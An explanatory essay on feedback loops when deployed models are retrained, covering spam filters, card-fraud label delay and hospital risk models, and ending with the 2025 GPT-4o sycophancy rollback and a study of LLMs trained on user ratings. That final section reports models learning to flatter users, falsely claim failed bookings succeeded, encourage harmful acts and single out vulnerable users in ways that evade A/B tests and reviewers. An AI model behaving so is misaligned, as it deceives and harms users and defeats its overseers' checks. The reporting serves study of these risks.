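The interval between releases matters because people respond to released models, not to training they never see. Under lazy deployment, the data keep the same distribution between releases, so the model gets close to the best fit for that distribution, and each release closes a fixed share of the gap to the stable model. Under greedy deployment, every adjustment also shifts the data a little. If people respond weakly, these shifts hardly matter and the operator benefits from using each example immediately, but progress is slow if people respond strongly. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' proof, the number of examples that greedy deployment needs grows roughly as 1/(γ − εβ)². When β and γ are both 1, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies that number by 64.

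Lazy deployment can also need far fewer releases if the operator gathers more and more examples before each one. The table shows roughly what each policy needs to reduce the squared distance from the stable model to 0.0001, leaving out constant factors, which can be large. In the table, k is the number of releases so far.

| Policy | Releases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
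| Lazy, with examples per release growing as k | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Lazy, growing as k² | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, growing as k⁴ | 10 | 100,000 |

A platform with plenty of data might choose to collect ten times as many examples to avoid 9,990 releases. Each release takes engineering work, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add that it also burdens the people who have to adapt to a new model.

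Their simulations agreed with the theory. In one, the model estimated the average of a quantity that rose with the estimate. Greedy deployment did better when this effect was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong. Short intervals between releases gave faster progress at first, but long ones gave better results in the end. A simulation of loan applicants showed the same pattern. Lazy deployment did much better when applicants could change their features a great deal, although neither policy was guaranteed to settle under those conditions.

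Neither policy allows for delay. In this theory, a release affects the next example, and that example arrives with its label. In practice, labels can be late and people can be slow to respond. If spammers take a week to respond to a new filter, the operator can update it many times before they do.

### Whoever updates more slowly moves first

*Strategic classification* is the study of people who change what a model sees in order to get a better result from it. Researchers usually describe it as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the operator leads by releasing a model and people follow by adapting to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who take time to adapt, and shows that the order depends on how often each side updates, because whoever updates more slowly in effect leads.

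The running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find messages that get past it. The operator therefore moves first and has to choose a filter that will still work after spammers have adapted to it.

Suppose the operator retrains the filter every two hours and the spammers change their messages once a week. The filter they see while writing will be replaced within hours, and for most of the week their messages will face filters already trained on them. Their success depends on how the filter reacts, so a sensible spammer plans for that reaction, which makes the spammers the leaders and the operator the follower.

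Perhaps surprisingly, both sides can do better when the operator follows. Zrnic and colleagues show this with linear regression, a method that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. In the simplest version there is one feature, and the operator multiplies it by a weight w. In this example the best weight without manipulation is 1. (The general version allows any number of features and any vector of true weights, and the figures below hold whenever that vector has norm 1.) People want a high predicted score. They can all raise their feature by an amount m without changing the true outcome, and their manipulation budget, B, limits m to 2. The operator's loss is half the average squared error. Above the unavoidable noise, it is

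½(1 − w)² + ½(mw)²,

and people gain mw in predicted score. The first term is the cost of giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the cost of being misled.

If people adapt faster than the operator updates, they raise the feature by the full 2 for any positive weight w the operator chooses. The operator's loss becomes ½(1 − w)² + 2w², which is smallest at w = 0.2. At that weight, the operator loses 0.4 and people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

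If the operator updates faster than people adapt, it responds to any shift m with its best weight, 1/(1 + m²). People then gain m/(1 + m²), which is largest when m is 1. At that shift, the operator sets the weight to 0.5 and loses only 0.25, while people gain 0.5. People use half their budget of 2 because a full shift would lower the weight to 0.2 and their gain to 0.4. With a budget of 1 or less, it makes no difference who moves first.

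Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, when only one class manipulates, like spammers among ordinary senders. Neither side is worse off if the operator follows. In simulations with a manipulation budget of 2, both sides did clearly better when the operator followed if manipulators made up 50% or 90% of cases. When manipulators made up 10%, it made no difference in the long run who led.

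These results seem to conflict with those of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who found that update intervals should be longer when people respond strongly to the model. The difference comes from their assumption that people respond to every release immediately, so no operator can update faster than people adapt.

Leading is also harder to learn than following. An operator that leads has to release slightly different models, wait each time for people to adapt, and compare the results. Zrnic and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds of this process, which would take more than 4,000 years at one release a month. The simulations are therefore better evidence of where the process ends than of what a real operator would experience.

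### What the result assumes

The analysis depends on several assumptions:

- The operator can react much faster than people change their behaviour, and knows how often they change it.
- People keep to a fixed pace. If they could choose it, both sides might slow down in order to lead.
- People learn over time what works best, taking the operator's reaction into account.
- A single summary describes everyone's behaviour, and in the two regression examples manipulation never changes the right label.
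- The operator's loss is convex, and each side always has exactly one best response to the other.

The finding that both sides prefer the operator to follow is narrower still, because Zrnic and colleagues show it only for their linear and logistic examples. The linear example also depends on the model having no constant term. Everyone in that example shifts by the same amount, so an operator that could subtract a constant from every score would cancel the shift, whoever moved first. This would not work in the logistic example, where only some people shift.

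Label delay undermines the first assumption. Zrnic and colleagues do not analyse late labels, but their model implies that an operator cannot react faster than it learns what happened. Suppose the operator that retrains its filter every two hours needs ten days to learn which messages were spam. It releases 84 versions in a week, none of them trained on labelled examples from that week. By the time the labels arrive, the spammers have changed their messages again. To follow the spammers' changes, the operator needs the label delay plus the update interval to be much shorter than the time between those changes.

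Late labels can even leave the operator worse off than if it had led. Suppose people in the regression example have settled on a shift of 1 and the operator on a weight of 0.5. If people suddenly raise their shift to 2, their gain doubles to 1.0, and the operator's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.625, above the 0.40 it would have if it led. The gain and loss stay at those levels until the operator has the labels it needs to correct the weight. If that takes two hours, people have little reason to raise their shift, but if it takes ten days, the temporary gain may outweigh the benefit of keeping the shift at 1.

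Spam reports from users can shorten the label delay, and the operator can see some changes in the messages without labels. But a system that reacts quickly gives people more chances to steer it. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who coordinated to make the pricing algorithm raise fares.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay may be another such case. In March 2016 the company blamed Tay's abusive posts on a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability it did not specify. That account doesn't establish how many of the posts came from training on users' messages, so it is uncertain whether a longer update interval would have prevented them.

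### Card fraud: a few quick labels and many late ones

A card company gets some labels quickly and most of them late. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on one that their industrial partner uses:

1. Security checks and hand-written rules refuse obviously fraudulent payments.
2. A model and further hand-written rules score the payments that go through.
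3. Investigators contact the holders of the cards with the most suspicious payments and label each payment as genuine or fraudulent.
4. The remaining payments wait for a label until the cardholder disputes them or enough time passes, for example a month. The company then treats undisputed payments as genuine.
5. At the end of the day, the company retrains the model.

As with the online shop's returns, retraining more often would barely make the late labels fresher. Only the investigators' labels arrive soon enough to cover this week's payments, and the model largely determines which payments they check. If the model gives a new kind of fraud a low score, the company may not find out until customers complain.

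*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) tests how best to combine investigators' labels with the labels that arrive late. It gives three reasons for not simply pooling the two. The investigators' labels are recent, while the late ones may be out of date. About half of the payments investigators check may be fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.2% of all payments. And the model chose the checked payments because they looked suspicious, so a classifier trained on them learns to separate real frauds from false alarms but may do badly on ordinary payments.

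The researchers therefore trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the late labels, and averaged the two probabilities of fraud. They replayed real European card payments from 2013 and 2014, with about 160,000 to 170,000 payments a day. Investigators could check 100 payments a day, and all other labels arrived after seven days. The first classifier had only the latest 700 checked payments, while the second had 16 days of late labels, or more than 2.5 million payments. Both were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The table shows alert precision, the share of the 100 daily alerts that were real frauds:

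| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Both, in separate classifiers | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Seven hundred recent labels were more useful than millions of older ones, but pooling the two lost most of the recent labels' benefit. On the 2013 data, separate classifiers for recent and older labels found about 70 frauds a day, compared with 56 when the labels were pooled, using the same number of checks. That was still less than a quarter of the roughly 304 daily frauds.

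The gain may come more from the weight given to recent labels than from training separate classifiers. In a second version of the experiment, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and 16 more on one day of late labels each. Alert precision on the 2013 data was 55.5% when all 17 had equal weight, and 68.3% when the classifier trained on the investigators' labels had half the total weight. They acknowledge that the two systems differ only in this weighting, though each also received labels for its own alerts. A pooled classifier that gave much more weight to recent labels might therefore have done nearly as well as separate ones.

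Recent labels also helped when the data changed suddenly. The researchers created such a change by joining payments from October 2013 to payments from September 2014. Alert precision fell from 75.8% in the first month to 39.1% in the second with pooled labels, but only from 78.8% to 59.4% with separate classifiers. Frauds may have been harder to find in the second month, but both systems were tested on the same payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same pair of classifiers and describes the investigators' labels as very important for dealing with drift.

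The seven-day delay is shorter than the month that the later paper gives as an example. With a longer delay, the late labels would probably be less useful and the investigators' labels more useful, so the company would depend more on labels that its own model selected. In the later paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that importance weighting, which Twitter used to correct its labels, did not effectively correct for this selection. One likely reason is that giving extra weight to some checked payments cannot make up for kinds of payment that investigators never check.

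Checking some payments at random would reveal frauds that the model misses, but it would take a lot of investigators' time. With fraud in 0.19% of payments, an investigator who checked ten random payments a day would find one fraud about every 53 days. Ten of the model's alerts might contain as many as seven frauds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore a request to check a payment if the only reason for it was that the label would be informative.

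Investigators can write a rule against a new tactic as soon as they recognise it, without waiting for the model to be updated. They can also read the rule and remove it if it causes too many false alarms, whereas they cannot interpret or edit the model. But the rules catch only the kinds of fraud that investigators have already discovered.

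## Hospital risk models: retraining on patients the model helped to treat

Hospital risk models predict which patients will die, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or come to other harm in the next hours or days, so that staff can prevent it. These predictions are performative in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because acting on them changes the outcome. When treatment prevents the harm, the prediction looks wrong in the records, and a hospital that retrains the model on those records trains it to rate similar patients as lower risk.

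### One thousand patients

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients on its wards, 100 will deteriorate with only ordinary care. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so the risk among flagged patients is 40%. Staff give all 200 extra treatment, which prevents half of the 80 deteriorations. The hospital's records now contain 200 patients with the danger signs the model uses to flag patients, and only 40 of them deteriorated.

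A model retrained on those records estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. That is correct for patients who get an alert and extra treatment, but half the true risk for patients who don't. If the hospital sends alerts at a risk of 25% or more, the retrained model triggers none for these patients. Staff go back to giving them ordinary care, and 80 of the next 200 deteriorate instead of 40.

Keeping older records slows this down. Suppose the hospital pools the new patients with 200 similar ones from before it had the model, 80 of whom deteriorated. The estimate is then 120 in 400, or 30%, and the alerts continue. With another 200 treated patients each year, the estimate falls to 26.7%, then 25%, then 24%, and the alerts stop after the fourth retraining.

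The records also make the current model look worse than it is. Only 20% of its alerts appear correct, instead of 40%, and it appears to have caught 40 of 60 deteriorations instead of 80 of 100. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) reports simulations of this effect on a published hospital model. In the simulations, measured performance fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model predicted as well as before. A hospital that relied on the measured performance might update or even abandon a model that works.

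### Why the records look like drift

Ordinary drift can leave the same records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) describes a study of heart-surgery patients in the UK from 2012 to 2019, in which the performance of five risk models declined as the data and the importance of different risk factors changed. In the example of the 200 patients, a better antibiotic for everyone could also have cut deteriorations from 80 to 40. The risk under ordinary care would then be 20%, and retraining would be the right response. The hospital cannot tell from the count of 40 deteriorations which explanation is true.

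Waiting longer for labels doesn't help either. In Twitter's training stream, a provisional negative became a positive if the user later clicked, but a prevented death stays a negative because the label accurately records that the patient survived.

A long label delay hides the problem. Suppose a model predicts death within a year, and the hospital retrains it every month on patients whose year is over. For the first 12 months, every retraining uses only patients admitted before the model went live, so the new versions show no sign of trouble. Patients whose care the model influenced then enter the data one month at a time. If the hospital trains on three years of patients, these patients make up only a third of the data at the end of the model's second year. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, also notes that the effects of a feedback loop may become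 visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Simulated retraining in intensive care

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the process with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied the share of the model's correct warnings that led staff to prevent the predicted outcome.

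*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a 2022 preprint, first simulates a model that predicts death. The model was trained on one period's patients, used in the next period, and then retrained on data that included the labels its use had altered. The researchers set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so any damage showed up as false alarms. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, from 44% to 27%. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 60% to 48%, or to 41% when half the correct warnings prevented a death.

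This effect is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and part of it may have another cause. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff paid them less attention. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, the model catches 90 of them and treatment saves four or five. This neglect adds about four deaths among patients who looked safe, and a model that must catch 90% of deaths then has to flag more patients like them. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include it. Drift is a less likely cause, since shuffling the admission dates made little difference.

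A successful model can also make patient records less useful for training a different model. In the second simulation, hospitals used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. Preventing 18 of those deaths lowered the new model's specificity from 63% to 58%, and preventing 185 lowered it to 54%. The mortality model had never been in use, so a hospital that checked only that model's history would miss the cause.

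The third simulation ran both models at once, without retraining. When staff acted on one model's warning, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction went out of date. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 141 of 23,053 mortality predictions went out of date. When they acted on 75%, 6,962 did, and the share of predictions that were both current and correct fell from 49% to 35%. Vaid and colleagues recommend making new predictions after every change in treatment, although collecting the necessary measurements is expensive.

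Models that diagnose an existing condition avoid the basic problem, because treatment cannot change what a patient already had. They can still affect later models by changing who gets treated first.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Retraining can also make the model overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient may die as a result. The record used for retraining then seems to confirm the prediction.

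Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this feedback loop using about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. They trained models on the first two years of data and updated them annually. In the worst case, doctors followed every prediction and every false alarm became a recorded death. An updated model did better than an unchanged one without the feedback loop, but worse with it. In a separate test, AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false-alarm rate kept rising from its initial 20%, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the deterioration.

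Earlier research had found that refitting on the past year's patients worked best against drift after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. With the feedback loop, this method was one of the worst choices, with false alarms rising much faster than when the model was refitted on all the data, including patients from before deployment. False alarms also rose more slowly when doctors ignored some of the predictions.

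In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the update interval. They kept the total number of new patients constant and updated the model after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 of them. When the model trained on all the data so far, the interval made no significant difference. When it trained only on a sliding window that began with 5,000 patients, more frequent updates made the final model clearly worse.

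The older records matter because they dilute the wrong labels. If there are 1,000 patients from before deployment and 2,000 from afterwards, and 90% would survive with normal care, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces 180 wrong labels in the new records. Those labels make up 6% of the pooled data but 9% of a window that holds only new patients. Each retraining on such a window can raise the false-alarm rate for the next group, and shorter intervals mean more retrainings for the same number of patients.

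Adam and colleagues deliberately left out outcomes that treatment prevents, so their result on update frequency may not apply exactly here. But the dilution works the same way, as the pooled estimate of 30% in the first example shows.

Hospitals often test a model in a *silent trial*, in which it makes predictions that staff never see. Because staff cannot act on the predictions, the trial cannot reveal either kind of feedback loop.

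### An estimate from a real ward

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts to help decide whether to retrain the model (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025). Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

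The researchers then simulated retraining at various rates of prevented outcomes. A rate of 10% best matched what they had observed. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. More frequent retraining would not necessarily increase the total loss, since each round would add fewer affected patients.

This result is much milder than that of Vaid and colleagues. Their model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining at half that rate. The simulations differ in their patients, outcomes and methods, so neither figure is a safe guide for another hospital. A hospital can get its own figure with little effort by reviewing 100 alerts.

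### Leaving the model alone, recalibrating or retraining

A hospital that sees fewer deteriorations than its model predicted can leave the model alone, retrain it fully, or recalibrate it. *Recalibration* rescales the model's probabilities to match recent outcomes but keeps patients in the same order of risk. In the example, where recorded deteriorations among flagged patients fell by half, the options compare as follows:

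| Response | Risk estimate if extra treatment caused the fall | Risk estimate if care improved for everyone | Can it change the order of patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | Correct | Too high | No |
| Recalibration | Too low | About right | No |
| Full retraining | Too low | Correct | Yes |

The order matters because treatment mainly affects flagged patients. Suppose 50 unflagged patients have milder signs and a 24% risk. The flagged patients' recorded risk is now 20%, so full retraining would rank the sickest patients below this milder group. Recalibration would keep the sickest patients ranked higher, but it could still push their estimated risk below the 25% needed for an alert.

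Vaid and colleagues retrained and recalibrated their models together, so their results don't show how recalibration would perform alone. They found no way of updating that worked in every setting, but a model that is never updated can also deteriorate. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias*, show that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to wrong probabilities. It is therefore sensible to find the cause of a change before retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI in pathology departments, also recommends treating retraining as an option after an investigation rather than an automatic response to every change.

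### Separating the effect of treatment from drift

The easiest remedy is to leave some patients out of the training data. In both of Adam and colleagues' papers, dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged worked best among the practical methods. But it discards most of the new evidence about high-risk patients. In the pooled example, it keeps the estimate at 40%, which is correct if only the extra treatment has changed, but the estimate would stay at 40% even if the real risk had fallen.

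Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule that drops flagged patients only if they did not deteriorate, and concluded that it may help. The rule can also overcorrect. Applied to the pooled data, it leaves 120 deteriorations among 240 patients, an estimated risk of deterioration of 50%.

A hospital could learn the true risk by withholding alerts for a random sample of patients. To estimate a 40% risk with a standard error of five percentage points, it would need to withhold alerts for about 96 flagged patients, and about 19 of them would deteriorate as a result. That is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help. Adam and colleagues also doubt that clinicians would accept random variation in a model's predictions, because similar patients could get different predictions. The hospital could avoid withholding alerts by comparing itself with hospitals that don't use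 the model, but those hospitals may have different patients and standards of care.

Hospitals can also record what staff did after each prediction. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this, though they say that hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had a system for it. Without such records, a hospital may have to exclude every flagged patient from future training. But the records aren't enough by themselves. Vaid and colleagues retrained the model with an extra input that marked patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and the model relied too heavily on that input and did worse on new patients.

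Doctors may also have planned the treatment before they saw the alert. Adam and colleagues suggest recording doctors' opinions before and after they see the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting the ward.

Causal modelling uses such records to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. In the simplest version, analysts compare flagged patients who got extra treatment with similar ones who did not. If 20% of the treated patients and 40% of the untreated ones deteriorate, treatment seems to halve the risk. But doctors may have skipped patients who looked well at the bedside, without recording why. If only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate as a result, an effective treatment will seem useless. Liley and colleagues set out a causal framework for updating risk scores, but Adam and colleagues consider some of its solutions impractical because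 they also require a model of the treatments.

The bank model's interest rates caused some of the defaults it predicted. A hospital's model can likewise remain accurate after deployment and still do harm, as van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Hospitals should therefore judge a model by its effect on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

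### Updates that doctors cannot explain

An update can cause problems for doctors even if its training data are sound. A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before the update and one after, and get different diagnoses. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for experts' inability to determine, by inspecting a model, why its current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input.

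An update that improves a model on average can make it worse for some patients, so the new answer isn't necessarily better. Doctors also learn from experience when to trust a model. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted this kind of knowledge, and the joint accuracy of people and model dropped sharply before recovering. If updates come faster than doctors can adjust, that accuracy may never fully recover.

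Hatherley compares three ways of updating:

| | Conventional | Dynamic | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Infrequent | Regular | Regular |
| Performance monitoring | Occasional | Constant | Constant |
| Collection of new training data | As needed | As needed | Ongoing |

Continuous updating in this sense makes monitoring, data collection and updating one permanent process, but the model need not train on each patient's data as they arrive. If hospitals update their copies of a model separately on local data, a doctor who works at two of them can get different answers on the same day.

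Standard explanation tools describe only the current version of a model. A tool could explain why two versions differ, but its explanations would be approximations, and plausible ones might make doctors overconfident. Developers could issue an "update card" listing what changed in each version's data, performance and known limits. Hatherley points out that update cards would be impractical for a model updated every other day, and that a general description may not help with a particular patient.

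Testing every version is essential but not enough, because an average can hide large differences between health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) used 227,091 hospital stays to evaluate the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, and many of its alerts were false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

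*AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that checks every update against the same 4,067 patients and rejects any version that catches less than 65% of sepsis cases. If those patients' records predate the model, its alerts cannot have altered their labels, but the records will gradually become outdated. The researchers tested the system over 11 rounds of public sepsis data, not in a working hospital.

Developers can also try to preserve the model behavior doctors already rely on. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old model was right about 800 patients and the new one is right about 760 of them, the score is 95%. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) develops a similar score based on how models rank patients. Hatherley notes that a higher score usually means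 giving up some improvement, and that conditions such as sepsis have no agreed test to show which model was right.

Treatment makes the score even less reliable. If an alert from the old version led staff to prevent a deterioration, it looks like a false alarm in the records, so that patient is left out of the score. A new version could stop flagging all the patients whom the alerts had helped and still score 100%.

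For high-stakes decisions, Hatherley therefore often prefers models simple enough for users to follow how they reach a prediction. He argues that such models often perform just as well as complex ones, despite the usual objection that they are less accurate, and that the joint performance of doctor and model matters more than the model's accuracy. He acknowledges that this argument depends on evidence from each use. A simple model retrained on patients whose deaths were prevented would also learn that dangerous signs are safe, but doctors would have a better chance of noticing the change.

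Another objection is that doctors should defer to whichever is more reliable, their own judgment or the model. Hatherley answers that it is often unclear which is more reliable, since this can differ between groups of patients.

He also considers the objection that he holds models to a double standard, since human experts change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. He answers that experts can explain themselves when asked, that small changes in what they know rarely transform their judgement, and that each expert affects fewer patients than a widely used model does. The last point is weak when applied to guidelines, which can affect millions of people. But a guideline committee can publish its reasons for a change, whereas the developers of an opaque model may not know why its output for a patient has changed.

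## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings that rewarded flattery

The developers of a chatbot, like doctors who use an updated hospital model, may not know why its answers have changed. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called *sycophancy*. OpenAI described the incident briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

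Researchers first studied sycophancy as agreement with a user's false claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France." *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes approval of the user's actions and self-image. If a user says they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that their actions make sense, it contradicts the user but still tells them what they want to hear.

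### How OpenAI built and tested the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. For each update, it tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in one new model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers on things such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them.

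The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-up is a proxy for the quality of an answer. It shows that the user approved, but people often can't tell until much later whether advice was good.

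OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It is unclear whether OpenAI had used ratings this way before. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's second account, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on ratings in this way for the first time after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first account mentions ratings as one of the ways it already taught its models.

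Before the release, OpenAI checked the new model in four ways:

- Offline tests measured its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality on stored prompts.
- Expert testers talked to it and judged how it behaved.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, looked mainly at harm by malicious users and at answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- *A/B tests* gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the current one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

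The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests could not have served as an independent check, because they counted thumbs-ups in the model's favour and training had already rewarded the model for earning them. If flattery raises ratings, it would have raised both the model's reward in training and its results in the tests.

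OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback showed that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday 28 April, the company began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

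### What OpenAI states and what others report

A later New York Times investigation describes the decision differently. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one version won the A/B tests because users came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, but managers approved it anyway. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* adds that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

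| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI states this |
| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal | OpenAI's early assessment, published without measurements |
| The ratings reward alone would have caused the sycophancy | An inference that goes beyond OpenAI's account |
| Testers identified sycophancy before the release | The Times reports this; OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it |
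| Return visits decided the release | The Times reports this; OpenAI mentions only positive signals from test users |

The ratings reward also can't explain every harmful conversation with ChatGPT that year. The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to the chatbot, three of whom died. But in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders had already received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times article, describes these emails as one of the first warning signs.

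### Why ten weeks between updates did not help

OpenAI released GPT-4o's updates in batches, at intervals thousands of times longer than those of Monolith or Twitter's advertising model. OpenAI therefore had time to examine the new version, but it relied on tests that measured approval and overrode the people who noticed a problem.

Ten weeks is also short compared with the delay of the labels that matter. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and start a business, and ChatGPT praises the plan. The user may need six months to find out whether the advice was good. With an update every ten weeks, OpenAI will have released two more versions by then, and it will probably never hear how the business did. A longer interval would not have helped unless OpenAI had also collected later judgements from users. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

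Users could recognise the flattery within a day or two because it was obvious in the answers themselves, and they did not have to wait to see how any advice turned out. If the new version had given equally bad advice in a neutral tone, they would have had less reason to complain that weekend.

Combining many changes in one release made it hard to identify the cause. Suppose the reward signals together score a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and three proposed changes reduce that lead by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.08. Each change passes when tested separately, because the candid answer stays at least 0.12 ahead. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.03. Leaving out any one of them would have prevented this, so it makes little sense to single one out as the cause. OpenAI similarly says that the real changes looked beneficial individually but may each have contributed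 to the problem.

OpenAI could have looked for such combinations by training extra versions of the model, each with one change left out. With ten changes, that would take ten extra versions, while testing every combination would take 1,024. A simpler precaution is to test the combined model for sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

OpenAI had kept the previous version, so it could roll back the update while still investigating the cause. The rollback also removed any improvements the update had made, and The Decoder reports that the earlier version had sycophancy problems too.

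### Earlier experiments with simulated users

Researchers had described the danger of training on user ratings several months before the incident. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta with safety training, and repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. The current version of the model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
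2. The simulated users give its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
3. A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the next version on the answers with especially good or bad ratings. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

The researchers used about 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds. At first they assumed that every user would reward the wrong behaviour, and the model learned it in all four:

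- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, which users could not see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want the trip after all.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
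- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. If a company trains each version on ratings of the previous one, each round takes one update interval. Five rounds would have taken nearly a year at GPT-4o's pace, but would take about a day for a model updated every five hours, as Cursor's coding model has been. If each version collects enough ratings, a long interval slows this process but does not stop it.

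In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then assumed, more realistically, that only some users would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and to encourage only them. This earns the model more reward because, if 20 users in 1,000 approve of encouragement and 980 object, encouraging everyone loses far more approval than it gains, while encouraging only the 20 loses none.

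Such targeting would be hard to detect in an A/B test. The overall approval rate could rise by at most two percentage points, and a rise would look like an improvement. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would find, on average, one with a user from the vulnerable group.

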